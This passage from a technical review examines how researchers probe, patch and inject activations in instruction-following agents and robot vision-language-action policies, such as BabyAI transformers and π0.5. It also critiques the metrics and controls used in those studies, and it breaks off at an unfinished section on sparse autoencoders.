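In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network's activations encode the BabyAI board. They trained a six-layer transformer to imitate a million successful runs of the platform's bot, without reinforcement learning. The "blindfolded" version receives the instruction, the initial board and the actions so far, but not the current board, so it has to work out where those actions have led to predict the bot's next move. Because this proved too hard to learn from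 the initial board alone, they also showed the network the final board in half of the training examples, but never during evaluation.

They then trained a small non-linear probe to reconstruct the current board from the activations at the latest action. The table gives the results for GoToLocal, the one-room level with distractors. The first column of numbers gives accuracy over the 36 cells where the agent can be. The other columns give mean average precision, which measures how well the probe ranks the cells that contain a given type or colour above the rest; a perfect score is 100. "Nearby" refers to the three-by-three square around the agent.

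| Source of the prediction | Agent's location | Types, whole board | Colours, whole board | Types, nearby | Colours, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial board, unchanged | 7.4 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 39.8 | 23.2 |
| Probe, untrained network | 10.2 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Probe, trained without instructions | 88.1 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 62.0 | 40.9 |
| Probe, trained with instructions | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |

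The agent's location is the best evidence that the network tracks the state of the world, because it changes during the episode and neither the initial board nor an untrained network reveals it. The whole-board scores are weaker evidence. Only the agent moves in this level, so most of the board stays the same, and repeating the initial board scores higher than the probe.

The network kept much more information about the colours on the board when it was trained with instructions. Without them, it kept hardly more than an untrained network. Yun and colleagues explain that types and colours occur only in the instructions, but the initial board also lists both. It seems more likely that the network trained without instructions had no use for colours, because they don't help predict the bot's target unless the network knows which colour the bot was told to find. An object also blocks the way whatever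 its colour. The network could still use types to tell whether anything is in the way, because "empty" counts as a type, which would explain why it kept some information about them.

A further experiment supports this reading. Yun and colleagues fixed the initial layout and showed the network no board, so colours appeared only in the instruction. Adding the instruction then raised the scores only a little, from 42.4 to 45.1 for nearby colours and from 55.8 to 61.3 for nearby types.

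The network that did receive the current board at every step lost some of that information between the module that encodes the board and the transformer. On the module's output, the probe scored 78.7 for colours on the whole board and 84.7 for colours nearby. At the action positions inside the transformer, even the best layer scored only 48.5 for the whole board, but still 83.4 for colours nearby. Yun and colleagues conclude that the transformer keeps what matters for the next move and discards the rest. However, the transformer can look up the encoded board again at every step, so the colours of distant objects may be available to it without appearing in the activations the probe received.

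This content may confound probes for the current objective. Near the end of a walk, the object next to the agent is usually its target, so a probe trained on "green ball" could score well by detecting what is next to the agent. Testing the probe on steps where the agent walks past some other object would show whether it detects the target or the nearby object.

### Goals freed from their wording

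Researchers inspecting an agent sometimes look for the words of an instruction in a part of the network where they are no longer needed. *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) gives the example of a robot in the middle of an empty room with a red square in the bottom right corner, and a second room that is identical except that the square is green. To follow "go to the red square" in the first room or "go to the green square" in the second, the robot turns towards the bottom right corner and moves straight ahead.

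Their "latent-goal" network has two streams, which encourages it to treat such tasks alike. One stream processes only the observation. The other combines the observation with the instruction and passes the result, the latent goal, through a narrow layer (16 units in most versions). The layers that choose the action receive only the output of the two streams. If both rooms produce the same latent goal, the agent can use what it learned about reaching red squares to reach a green one. The action layers need no training on the new word, as long as the goal stream can match it to the right object.

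León and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train these agents to follow instructions written in temporal logic instead of English. A typical instruction means "avoid grass until you reach an axe or a sword". A separate program splits longer formulas into single tasks and passes them to the network one at a time, so the network doesn't have to store which tasks are finished, and an inspector can read the agent's progress from the program.

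The agents trained on maps of up to 10 by 10 cells. León and colleagues then tested them on unfamiliar instructions, such as avoiding orange lava when "orange" and "lava" had only described things to reach. On a scale where 100 is the best single run, the best latent-goal network scored 65.3 on maps of 22 by 22 cells in a Minecraft-like world, against 49.2 for the best ordinary network. In MiniGrid, the software on which BabyAI is built, it scored 29.7 against 24.3. Not every network benefited, and one that relied on attention got worse on the smaller Minecraft-like maps. But performance dropped when León and colleagues widened the narrow layer or gave the first stream access to the task, which suggests that the separation was useful.

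The words of the instruction become harder to detect in the latent goal as the network abstracts further from them. A probe for "red" or "green" might fail on the latent goal even though the agent needed the colour word to find the square. The latent goal may also change whenever the agent turns, because the direction to the square changes while the instruction stays the same. It makes more sense to probe the instruction encoder for the words and the latent goal for the target's direction or position.

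The rewards don't show that the two rooms produce the same latent goal. The narrow layer makes it harder for the network to keep the colour but doesn't rule it out. Even with only two usable values each, the layer's 16 units would allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, far more than the 11 × 8 = 88 pairs of colour and shape in León and colleagues' version of MiniGrid. An inspector could measure how far the latent goal moves when only the square's colour and the word for it change, and compare that with how far it moves when the square is in another corner. If the network has dropped the colour, the first distance should be close to zero.

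### Subgoals nobody labelled

Labels taken from the instruction miss any step that the instruction leaves out, such as fetching the key to a locked door.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* examines whether a transformer represents subgoals that are not labelled in its training data. The transformer learns by imitation to predict an expert's moves in a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured cells. The expert visits colours in a set order, and each subgoal is a fixed pair of colours, visited one after the other. The transformer also receives no instructions or rewards, so it can infer the expert's subgoal only from the expert's moves.

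The researchers then fitted linear probes, using the true subgoals as labels. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and rose to about 50% around the middle of the network. There are four subgoals, so guessing would give 25% if they were equally common. The probe's confidence in the correct subgoal also rose as an episode went on and the expert's behaviour revealed more about that subgoal.

The probe's 50% accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of a perfect observer, which would be below 100%. Suppose the expert's first moves towards a subgoal fit all four possibilities equally well, and the subgoal becomes obvious halfway there. A perfect observer would then be right 25% of the time in the first half and 100% in the second, or 62.5% overall. The actual ceiling depends on how early the subgoal can be inferred from the expert's moves. An instruction-following agent has usually been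 told its goal, so 50% accuracy would be harder to excuse in a probe of such an agent.

These probes still needed someone to know the subgoals. The same study introduces a second network, the metacontroller, that finds them without labels. It learns to adjust the hidden states of the frozen transformer so that the expert's moves become easier to predict. The adjustment depends on a code z, which the metacontroller updates at each step:

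zₜ = βₜ · z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) · zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code, and βₜ is a number between 0 and 1. A value close to 0 keeps the old code, and a value close to 1 replaces it with the new one. β settled close to 0 or 1 and jumped when the expert moved on to its next subgoal, even though the training objective did not explicitly reward rare switches. The same happened with a simulated four-legged robot.

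During this training, the metacontroller sees the whole recorded episode, including what happens later. It also depended on the earlier training. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller mostly switched only once, at the start. So the transformer's hidden states probably reflected the division into subgoals before the metacontroller used them. It is not yet known whether the method would find an errand the instruction doesn't mention, such as fetching a key, in an agent that follows instructions.

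### Translating latent states into sentences

*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) trains a network called Somniloquy to describe an agent's latent states in whole sentences, whereas a probe's output is limited to a fixed list of answers. The agent is Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning agent with a world model. This model is a network that predicts how the agent's latent state will change after each action, so Dreamer can use it to simulate a plan without acting. Somniloquy turns the resulting sequence of latent states into a description of what the agent will do and what will happen.

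The translator is a transformer that learns from pairs of latent states and sentences. A hand-written program, the narrator, produces the sentences from the simulator's true state. Barker and Leonetti tried training the world model on the translation error too, much as van der Meer and colleagues let their probe change the agent. The translations were about equally good either way, so the latent states could be translated without this extra training.

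To evaluate a translation, Barker and Leonetti had the agent carry out the 16-step plan and compared the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. They report high scores in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, and somewhat lower and more variable scores in a simulated kitchen. The score, BLEU-4, measures how many runs of one to four words the two texts share, so a translation can get the objective wrong and still score high. "The agent went to the red key" scores 0.64 against "the agent went to the blue key", and a 30-word description with one wrong word in the middle would score about 0.91.

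Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that a mismatch could come from a bad translation or from a wrong prediction by the world model. A match is easier to interpret, but the translation can only cover what the narrator was written to describe. It also describes what the agent will do, not why. If the agent will pass the red key on its way to the box, an accurate description of its route doesn't show which of the two is its goal.

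A further experiment, in BabyAI's GoToLocal, tests more strictly whether the translator identifies the right object. Barker and Leonetti trained four policies entirely inside the world model, each for one goal, such as "go to the red key", and gave them no instruction as input. A policy earned its reward when the translation of its latent states first contained the goal sentence. After 100 updates, all four reached the correct object in every test episode in the real environment. If the translator had regularly confused the red key with the blue ball, the policies would have learned to go to the wrong place.

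However, the room was the same in every episode. The translator could have learned to write "red key" whenever the agent reached a certain corner, without any information about colour or shape. Moving the key to another corner would test this, provided the world model had also been trained on rooms with different layouts.

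## Changing hidden states to find out what drives the actions

Jiang and colleagues could read the instructed object from a robot's hidden states while the robot reached for a different one. So finding out which activations the actions depend on requires changing the activations and seeing what the agent does. The robot policies in the experiments below all learned from demonstrations. The methods can also be used on agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the results may not carry over.

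### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two runs of the same network that differ in one respect, such as a word in the instruction. The researcher records the activations in the first run, copies some of them into the same place in the second run, and lets the network compute the rest as usual. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the copied activations contain something that differs between the runs and affects the output.

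Wulff and Cangelosi call the run with the original instruction clean and the run with the altered instruction corrupted. The effect of patching layer l is

effect(l) = M(corrupted run with clean activations at layer l) − M(corrupted run),

where M is a number computed from the output. They use the flow-matching loss, which is the error in the direction that the action expert predicts.

Suppose that the loss is 0.10 for "put the mug on the left plate" and rises to 0.50 when the inspector changes "left" to "right". Copying in the clean activations of layer 5 brings it down to 0.20. The effect is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, and the share of the damage that the patch repairs is

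(0.50 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%.

The percentages restored by patching different layers can overlap, so the 75% for layer 5 isn't its share of the computation. If the difference between "left" and "right" passes through layer 3 on its way to layer 5, patching layer 3 alone might also restore 75%, for a total of 150%. The result also doesn't show that the network needs layer 5, because the same information may reach the output by another route. To test that, the inspector copies the corrupted activations of layer 5 into the clean run. If the loss stays near 0.10, the network can do without layer 5's clean activations.

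To test the BabyAI agent, an inspector can run it with the instructions "go to the ball before the box" and "go to the box before the ball", in the same room and from the same starting square. The inspector then copies the LSTM's memory from the second run into the first before the agent reaches either object. If the agent turns towards the box, the memory affects its choice of target. But the instruction vector also rescales the visual features at every step, so the original instruction keeps entering the network and may send the agent back to the ball a few steps later. In that case, the inspector should repeat the patch at every step, or patch the instruction vector as well, before concluding that the memory is unimportant.

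### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run for every place the inspector wants to test. The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers and prepares 50 actions at once, so patching each layer at each action position would take 900 runs for a single example. Attribution patching estimates all 900 effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients:

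effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M.

Here a is the activation, and ∇M is the gradient of M with respect to a, computed in the corrupted run. The formula assumes that M changes at this rate all the way from the corrupted activation to the clean one.

Attribution patching can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose an activation a is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and the loss is 0.50 − 0.10a − 0.20a². Patching in the clean value lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.20, an effect of −0.30. Attribution patching uses only the slope at a = 0, which is −0.10, so its estimate is −0.10, a third of the real effect.

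Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied this error in language models. If δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, the largest part of the error is usually ½·δᵀHδ. In the example, H is −0.40, which gives ½ · (−0.40) = −0.20, the missing amount. Zhang and Wang traced this curvature mainly to the network downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

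They recommend dividing the size of this correction by the size of the original estimate. A ratio near or above 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example, the ratio is 0.20/0.10 = 2. Computing the correction takes one more backward pass, so an inspector can screen every component with little computation and correct only the doubtful ones.

*AtP* (2024) describes two ways in which attribution patching can miss an important component of a language model. Attention may be saturated, so that a tiny change in its inputs has no effect even though a large one would, or large positive and negative effects may cancel. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), also on language models, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were on average too large by a factor of about two. An inspector needs to check a sample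 of the estimates against real patches, because they can be too low or too high.

### Instructions that the network encodes but may not need

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang apply instruction tests, probes and patching to five VLAs. They ran more than 420,000 episodes in total. The table gives success rates on the four LIBERO suites with the correct instruction and with no instruction.

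| Policy | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% / 5.8% | 91.0% / 31.6% | 91.0% / 55.0% | 86.4% / 56.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% / 12.0% | 100.0% / 96.0% | 92.0% / 58.0% | – |
| X-VLA | 94.0% / 10.0% | 100.0% / 60.0% | 98.0% / 48.0% | 87.6% / 28.0% |
| SmolVLA | – | 89.2% / 0.0% | – | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0% / 0.0% | 93.0% / 70.0% | – | 83.0% / 67.0% |

Every policy tested on LIBERO-Goal failed most of the time without an instruction, as expected, since all ten tasks share a scene. In LIBERO-Object, where each scene has only one task, success rates without an instruction ranged from 96% for OpenVLA-OFT to zero in 500 episodes for SmolVLA. SmolVLA also failed when the instruction was a single word or an irrelevant phrase, which suggests that unfamiliar text disrupts it. It probably didn't lack information, because the scene identified the task. However, a version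 of SmolVLA trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, succeeded 82% of the time on easy tasks without an instruction, compared with 85% with one.

Negation had no useful effect on π0.5. When told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

Grant and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden states to distinguish kinds of instruction, including correct, empty and negated ones and ones that named a different object. They report over 99% accuracy in the late layers of all five VLAs, although their table of probe results gives the figure only for π0.5 (99.3%). OpenVLA-OFT's 96% success on LIBERO-Object shows that this information can have little effect on behaviour. But the categories are coarse, so a probe can distinguish an empty instruction from a negated one without identifying which object the robot should pick up.

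In another test, changing the object's name in the instruction had no significant effect on where π0.5's gripper ended up. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start a task, but that the name doesn't determine where the gripper goes. This is hard to reconcile with π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone doesn't show which task to do, unless π0.5 responds to whole familiar sentences and not to a single swapped noun.

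### Injecting another task into a whole episode

A patch at one time step may have little visible effect, because the robot looks again and corrects its course. Activation injection repeats the patch at every step of an episode. Grant and colleagues recorded a successful run of task A, then placed the robot in the scene for task B with the instruction for task B. At each step t they replaced the activations h at the chosen layers:

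hₜ(run B) ← hₜ(run A).

If these activations represent a task such as "pick up the cup", the robot might look for the cup in its new surroundings. If they represent a particular movement, it should repeat the path from the first scene.

Grant and colleagues overwrote the hidden states in layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert at all 50 action positions. The robot's movements resembled task A more than task B in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and it completed task B in only 2.6%.

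They repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, using π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The model succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They tested injection with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking one block on another. When they told the arm to move the toy but injected the activations for stacking, it stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. With the instruction and activations swapped, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. In 49 trials without injection, the arm never did the task it hadn't been told to do.

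Grant and colleagues then moved the object that the injected task required by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the gripper went to where the object had been during the recording. It closed on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there. They conclude that the policy runs "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

The choice of layers limits what this result can show. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two. Once the injection overwrites them at every action position, the camera image can hardly influence the movement. Grant and colleagues confirm in an appendix that the injection reproduces the recorded action exactly if the policy also starts from the recorded noise. The arm was therefore replaying recorded commands, which led it to the recorded position.

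A policy that located objects perfectly would do the same under this injection if it had converted the location into motor commands by layer 16. The uninjected policy did reach for the displaced object. The experiment is good evidence that the last layers of the expert specify a movement rather than an object to look for, but much weaker evidence that the policy as a whole has memorized fixed positions. Grant and colleagues cite more relevant behavioural evidence for that claim from LIBERO-PRO, where π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when objects were moved.

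### What the override rate measures

The 99.6% figure is an override rate, which depends on the direction of the robot's actions. The cosine similarity of two action vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At each step, Grant and colleagues compute

Δₜ = cos(injected action, action in run A) − cos(injected action, action in run B).

A positive Δₜ means that the action resembles task A more closely. They treat steps with Δₜ between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties and leave them out, so the override rate is

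Pr(Δₜ > 0.05, given that |Δₜ| > 0.05).

Suppose 38 of 100 steps clearly resemble task A, 2 clearly resemble task B, and 60 are ties. The override rate is 38/40 = 95%, although the robot clearly followed task A in fewer than half of the steps. Grant and colleagues therefore also report the share of all steps with Δₜ above 0. For some models, they computed this share from the gripper's velocity instead of the action vectors.

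| Policy | Success at task B | Override, ties excluded | Ties included, action direction | Ties included, gripper velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | – | – |

Including ties hardly affects the result for π0.5, which had almost none. In X-VLA, 60% of the steps were ties, and including them lowers the rate from 99.8% to 39.5%, about what one would get if almost none of the tied steps leaned towards task A. SmolVLA's figure comes from classifying whole episodes, without ties.

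GR00T's rate fell from 57.0% to 6.7%, and ties cannot explain the drop because they made up only 5.6% of its steps under the velocity measure. An action vector also includes the gripper's rotation and opening, so a robot might match task A in those components while moving somewhere else. The two figures also come from different numbers of episodes, 270 and 180. Injection reliably stopped GR00T from doing task B, but there is little evidence that it made the robot do task A.

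Comparing whole paths gives a stricter test. Dynamic time warping matches the points of two paths in order, allowing one to run faster than the other, and measures the remaining distance between them. By this measure, π0.5's path was closer to task A in 90.7% of the LIBERO-Goal episodes and 86.4% of the LIBERO-Spatial ones. On the long tasks, it was closer in only 45.8% of 24 episodes, compared with 95.8% when measured by action direction. Grant and colleagues attribute this gap to injected runs that ended early, which makes a shorter path look closer.

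#### Comparing the injection with random activations

Overwriting a network's activations with anything unusual might push the robot into some familiar movement. If that movement often resembled task A, the robot could appear to perform task A regardless of what was injected. Grant and colleagues tested this with a norm-matched random control. At each step, they drew a random unit vector r and injected r·‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of the recorded activation vector. The replacement kept that vector's length but none of its other information.

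In 50 simulated episodes of π0.5, the random vectors produced movements like task A in 22% of cases and like task B in 42%, while 36% were unclear. The robot never completed task B. In a larger test of 200 episodes, the movements were closer to task A 45.5% of the time, which is about chance. On the real arm, random vectors led to the injected task in 1 of 48 trials. Large disturbances can therefore ruin the task, but redirecting the robot requires the recorded activations.

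Random vectors are a weak control, however, because they also lack the features that real activations share. Grant and colleagues tried a stronger control on LIBERO-Goal by injecting the recorded activations from task A in shuffled order. The override rate fell only from 100% to 87%. A robot can't retrace a path by executing its movements in random order, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that the robot retraced the path. The rate may stay high because the shuffled movements still tend to take the robot in the same overall direction.

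The noise in flow matching adds another complication. A policy that starts from noise ε_B but receives the activations recorded with noise ε_A ends up with

final action = action from run A + (ε_B − ε_A).

In two examples from simulation, this error was 2.18 and 3.73, while the action had a length of only 1.03. On the real arm, Grant and colleagues removed the error by reusing the recorded noise. They didn't do this in the simulations, yet the override rate there was still close to 100%. The rate can therefore show the general direction of π0.5's movements, but the path comparison and the real-arm results are stronger evidence that it repeated task A's path.

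They also varied the strength of the injection by mixing the recorded activations with the robot's own. When a quarter of the mixture came from task A, only 4 of 35 episodes resembled task A, but successes at task B fell from 34 to 19. When half did, 34 of 35 episodes resembled task A. A weak injection can therefore disrupt the instructed behaviour without replacing it, and someone who recorded only task success could not tell these two effects apart.

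### Where the goal becomes a location

Grant and colleagues argue that the backbone selects the goal while the action expert holds the coordinates. In SmolVLA, injecting hidden states from another task into the expert produced an override rate of 78.6%, compared with 25.6% for the backbone. The robot went to the wrong place after injections into the expert, but mostly stalled after injections into the backbone.

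Probes of π0.5 also recovered more information about the goal from the backbone than from the expert. The backbone's accuracy was 10 points higher when comparing the best layer of each (76.4% against 66.4%) and 6 points higher when comparing the last layers (68.9% against 62.6%). Grant and colleagues compare the backbone's best layer with the expert's last layer, which gives a larger gap of 14 points.

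In a more direct test, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with an equally long string of meaningless function words, then tried to restore the goal by changing only the backbone's hidden states at those words. In LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 139 of 150 episodes with the true instruction and 12 with the meaningless text. Copying in the average states from the true instruction raised the count from 12 to 137. Adding a single direction, the average difference between the two sets of states, raised it to 113. Adding a random direction of the same size gave 6 successes, and adding the direction for a different task gave 2.

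The 137 successes are unsurprising, since the experimenters had put a processed copy of the instruction back in its original place. The single-direction result is more informative because it shows that much of what π0.5 needs to choose among these tasks fits in one vector shared by all the word positions. The edit worked in layers 2 and 5 but not in layers 9 and 13, so information about the goal probably leaves the instruction's word positions early in the network. Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but failed in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. All of these tests supplied missing information about the goal, so they don't show whether the edit could override a competing instruction.

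In another experiment in the same study, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of one batch of LIBERO-Goal episodes without an instruction, and injecting backbone activations from a normal run raised this to 80%. The normal run had the correct instruction, and the injected activations must have contained its effects, because the LIBERO-Goal scene alone doesn't identify the task. The result therefore doesn't establish that visual context dominates, although Grant and colleagues present it as evidence of this, and Wulff and Cangelosi cite it as showing that such policies are effectively vision-only.

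#### Swapping objects and positions separately

When a patch makes a robot reach for a banana instead of an apple, the patch may have transferred the word "banana", the banana's location, or a different picture of the table. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these. The researchers used 13 pairs of household objects, placed each pair in two layouts with left and right swapped, and asked for one object or the other. They patched activations from one situation into another in three VLAs: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot.

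Suppose the robot has to pick up an apple on the left, with a banana on the right. The recorded run can differ from this task in three ways, and each type of transferred information should produce a different pattern of results.

| What the patch transfers | Recorded run: banana, also on the left | Recorded run: banana, on the right | Recorded run: apple, on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture of the layout | robot goes right | stays left | robot goes right |
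| The name of the object | robot goes right | robot goes right | stays left |
| The location of the target | stays left | robot goes right | robot goes right |

If the patch transfers only the layout (first row), the robot still looks for an apple, but it now has information from a scene in which the apple is on the right.

The researchers measured how far each patch moved the robot's predicted path τ towards the other object:

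E = (τ_patched − τ_original) · (τ_other − τ_original) / ‖τ_other − τ_original‖².

Here τ_other is the path the policy predicts when the instruction asks for the other object in the original scene. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in that direction and 1 if it moves the path all the way.

They first patched what the action expert receives from the backbone. When the target's location differed between the runs, the patch redirected the robot. When the object and the layout changed but the location stayed the same, the magnitude of E was at most 0.022. The expert therefore seems to receive the target's location and make little use of its name. Most of the effect came from one to three neighbouring layers. In MolmoBot, whose backbone has 36 layers, the connection at layer 24 alone accounted for more than half of the shift, and a group of three around it accounted for nearly 70%.

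Patching hidden states inside the backbone shows how the location arises. In the early layers, the image tokens carry the layout and the noun in the instruction carries the choice of object. Copying the early state of "banana" into a run whose instruction named the apple sent the robot to the banana's position in that run's scene. In later layers, patching the text tokens changed where the robot went even when both runs had the same instruction and only the objects had changed places, so the words' hidden states already contained the target's location. In π0.5, the image tokens also carry this location, because they can attend to the instruction.

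The new experiments revise the roles that Grant and colleagues proposed for the backbone and the expert. The backbone both selects the object and locates it, and the expert converts that location into a movement. The two studies are compatible if the coordinates in Grant and colleagues' last expert layers are a later form of the location that the backbone supplied. The new experiments also indicate that the scene has its influence before those layers, which is why an injection there cuts it off.

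The researchers patched only the first time step of each episode, with two possible positions, so their findings might not hold for whole episodes. They partly checked this by removing connections from MolmoBot. A version trained with only layers 23 to 25 connected to the expert succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 complete episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they instead fine-tuned the original with a single connection, the success rate was 44.5% with layer 24 and 17.8% with layer 12. The layers that mattered at the first step were therefore sufficient for whole tasks, but the original model also uses others, since patching all the other connections together still had an appreciable effect.

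### Corrupted instructions in the action expert

Wulff and Cangelosi studied how smaller changes to an instruction affect the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways.

| Corruption | Example | What an obedient robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" | the same as before |
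| More general term | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" | the same, if only one object fits |
| Reversed direction | "left plate" becomes "right plate" | something different |
| Absent object | "mug" becomes "trombone" | no correct action |
| Empty instruction | no text | no task specified |

Researchers used attribution patching to estimate, at every layer of the action expert, how much restoring the clean output of the attention component would change the loss. They checked a selection of these layers with activation patching.

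Reversing a direction had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Empty instructions also had strong effects, particularly in GR00T's late layers. In GR00T, language had most of its influence in about the first ten layers, with a repeating pattern that matches the layers where the action module attends to the backbone. In π0.5, language had the most influence in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and again towards the end.

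Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T, replacing an object's name with that of a random object changed the estimates about as much as replacing it with a synonym. If "trombone" and "cup" have the same effect when they replace "mug", the model is probably reacting to an unfamiliar word in that position and making little use of its meaning.

The size of an internal change was also a poor guide to its importance. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the clean and corrupted hidden states using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of states arrange the same inputs. Reversed directions barely altered this arrangement in GR00T, yet they had some of the largest effects on the loss. A search limited to layers where the hidden states changed a lot would have missed them.

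#### When the approximation fails

Estimates from attribution patching correlated strongly with the effects of real patches for GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (r = 0.089). Rank correlations were similar (0.972 and 0.097), so attribution patching also failed to put π0.5's effects in the right order.

Reversed directions caused some of the worst errors. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, attribution patching predicted that the clean activations would raise the loss by 0.0002 to 0.0013, but real patches lowered it by about 0.05 to 0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251.

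The wrong signs make some of the other findings about π0.5 uncertain, because the findings for most layers rely on attribution patching. Wulff and Cangelosi also note that late layers of both models have negative effects, and suggest that later components may be compensating for the corruption. By their formula, however, a negative effect means that the clean activation lowered the loss, which is the ordinary case. It is the positive effects that need an explanation, and in π0.5 some of them may be approximation errors.

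It isn't clear why the method works for one model and fails for the other. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that non-linear effects accumulate over the layers between the patch and the output. Zhang and Wang's score could test this by showing whether π0.5's curvature is large compared with the estimates, but they developed it on language models and didn't apply it to robot policies.

#### What the loss can show

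Wulff and Cangelosi scored every prediction against the original demonstration, even when the corrupted instruction called for a different action. Suppose the demonstration shows the robot putting a mug on the left plate, but the corrupted instruction specifies the right plate. A robot that correctly goes right gets a high loss, and so does one whose behavior the change has disrupted. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their results show whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the language correctly.

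In most LIBERO-10 scenes, the task can be inferred from the scene alone, which may explain why corrupting nouns had such small effects. The same models might depend on nouns much more in LIBERO-Goal. The large effects of corrupting directions are also hard to compare with those of other corruptions, because that test could include only instructions with a word such as "left" and so covered a different set of tasks.

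Finally, each prediction starts from a moment in a recorded demonstration, when the arm may already be holding the mug above the left plate. The results therefore can't show which plate the robot would have chosen if it had started the task with the altered instruction.

### How an instruction can matter without deciding the outcome

Grant and colleagues found that robots often complete their task without an instruction, while Wulff and Cangelosi found that small changes to the instruction affect how the next action is computed. These results are compatible because the first study counts completed tasks and the second measures shifts in a continuous loss.

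An invented policy shows how both can be true. It gives each object on the table a score and goes to the one with the highest. From the scene alone, a bowl that it often picked up in training gets 10 points and a bottle gets 0. The object named in the instruction gets 4 more. If the inspector asks for the bowl, the bowl scores 14 and the bottle scores 0. If the inspector asks for the bottle, the bowl scores 10 and the bottle scores 4, so the robot still goes to the bowl.

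The instruction reduces the bowl's lead from 14 points to 6. A probe could identify which object the instruction named, and patching the 4 points from one run into the other would change the scores. If the scores also affect how fast or directly the arm moves, the loss would change too. But the robot picks up the bowl in both cases and would probably do so without any instruction.

If the scene gave the bowl only 3 points, the same 4 points would decide the outcome. LIBERO-Goal is close to this case, since its scene favours none of the ten tasks. The example also fits Fang and colleagues' finding that robots reached the instructed object more often after the familiar one was removed.

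A patching experiment can therefore find a real effect of the instruction in a policy that almost never obeys it. To find out whether the effect is large enough to matter, a researcher has to patch the activations in a scene with two reachable targets, keep the patch in place while the robot moves, and record which object it reaches. The experiments with swapped objects come closest, but they predicted the path from the first time step and didn't let the patched robot complete it. Grant and colleagues let the robot move, but mostly injected activations so late in the network that the scene could no longer counteract them. Their edits to the backbone avoid that problem, and repeating them with a competing instruction in place of the meaningless text would show whether the edited goal can override that instruction.

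## Finding and steering individual features

Injecting a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, so researchers can't tell which part made the robot change course. A probe isolates one property, but someone must first think of that property and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder splits hidden states into thousands of candidate features without using labels. Researchers can then remove or strengthen each feature and watch what the robot does. All the policies in this section learned from demonstrations.

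### Training a sparse autoencoder

A single unit in a VLA rarely corresponds to a property a person could name. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units by encoding each property as a direction across many units in the latent space. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover those directions.

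In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five VLAs. Each converts a hidden state h into a list of feature activations z, then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them:

z = TopK(W·(h − b)),  ĥ = Wᵀ·z + b

Each row of W is the direction of one feature, and there are four or eight times as many features as numbers in h. TopK keeps the 64 largest activations and sets the others to zero. In π0.5's action expert, h has 1,024 numbers, so an eightfold expansion gives 8,192 features. Fewer than 1% of them are active at a time.

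Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². Without the limit of 64, the autoencoder could copy h perfectly using directions that mean nothing. Some features might never reach the top 64 and would then go untrained, so a small extra term in the loss trains up to 512 inactive features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. Other sparse autoencoders have no fixed limit and instead add a penalty for active features to the loss.

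### Giving a feature a label

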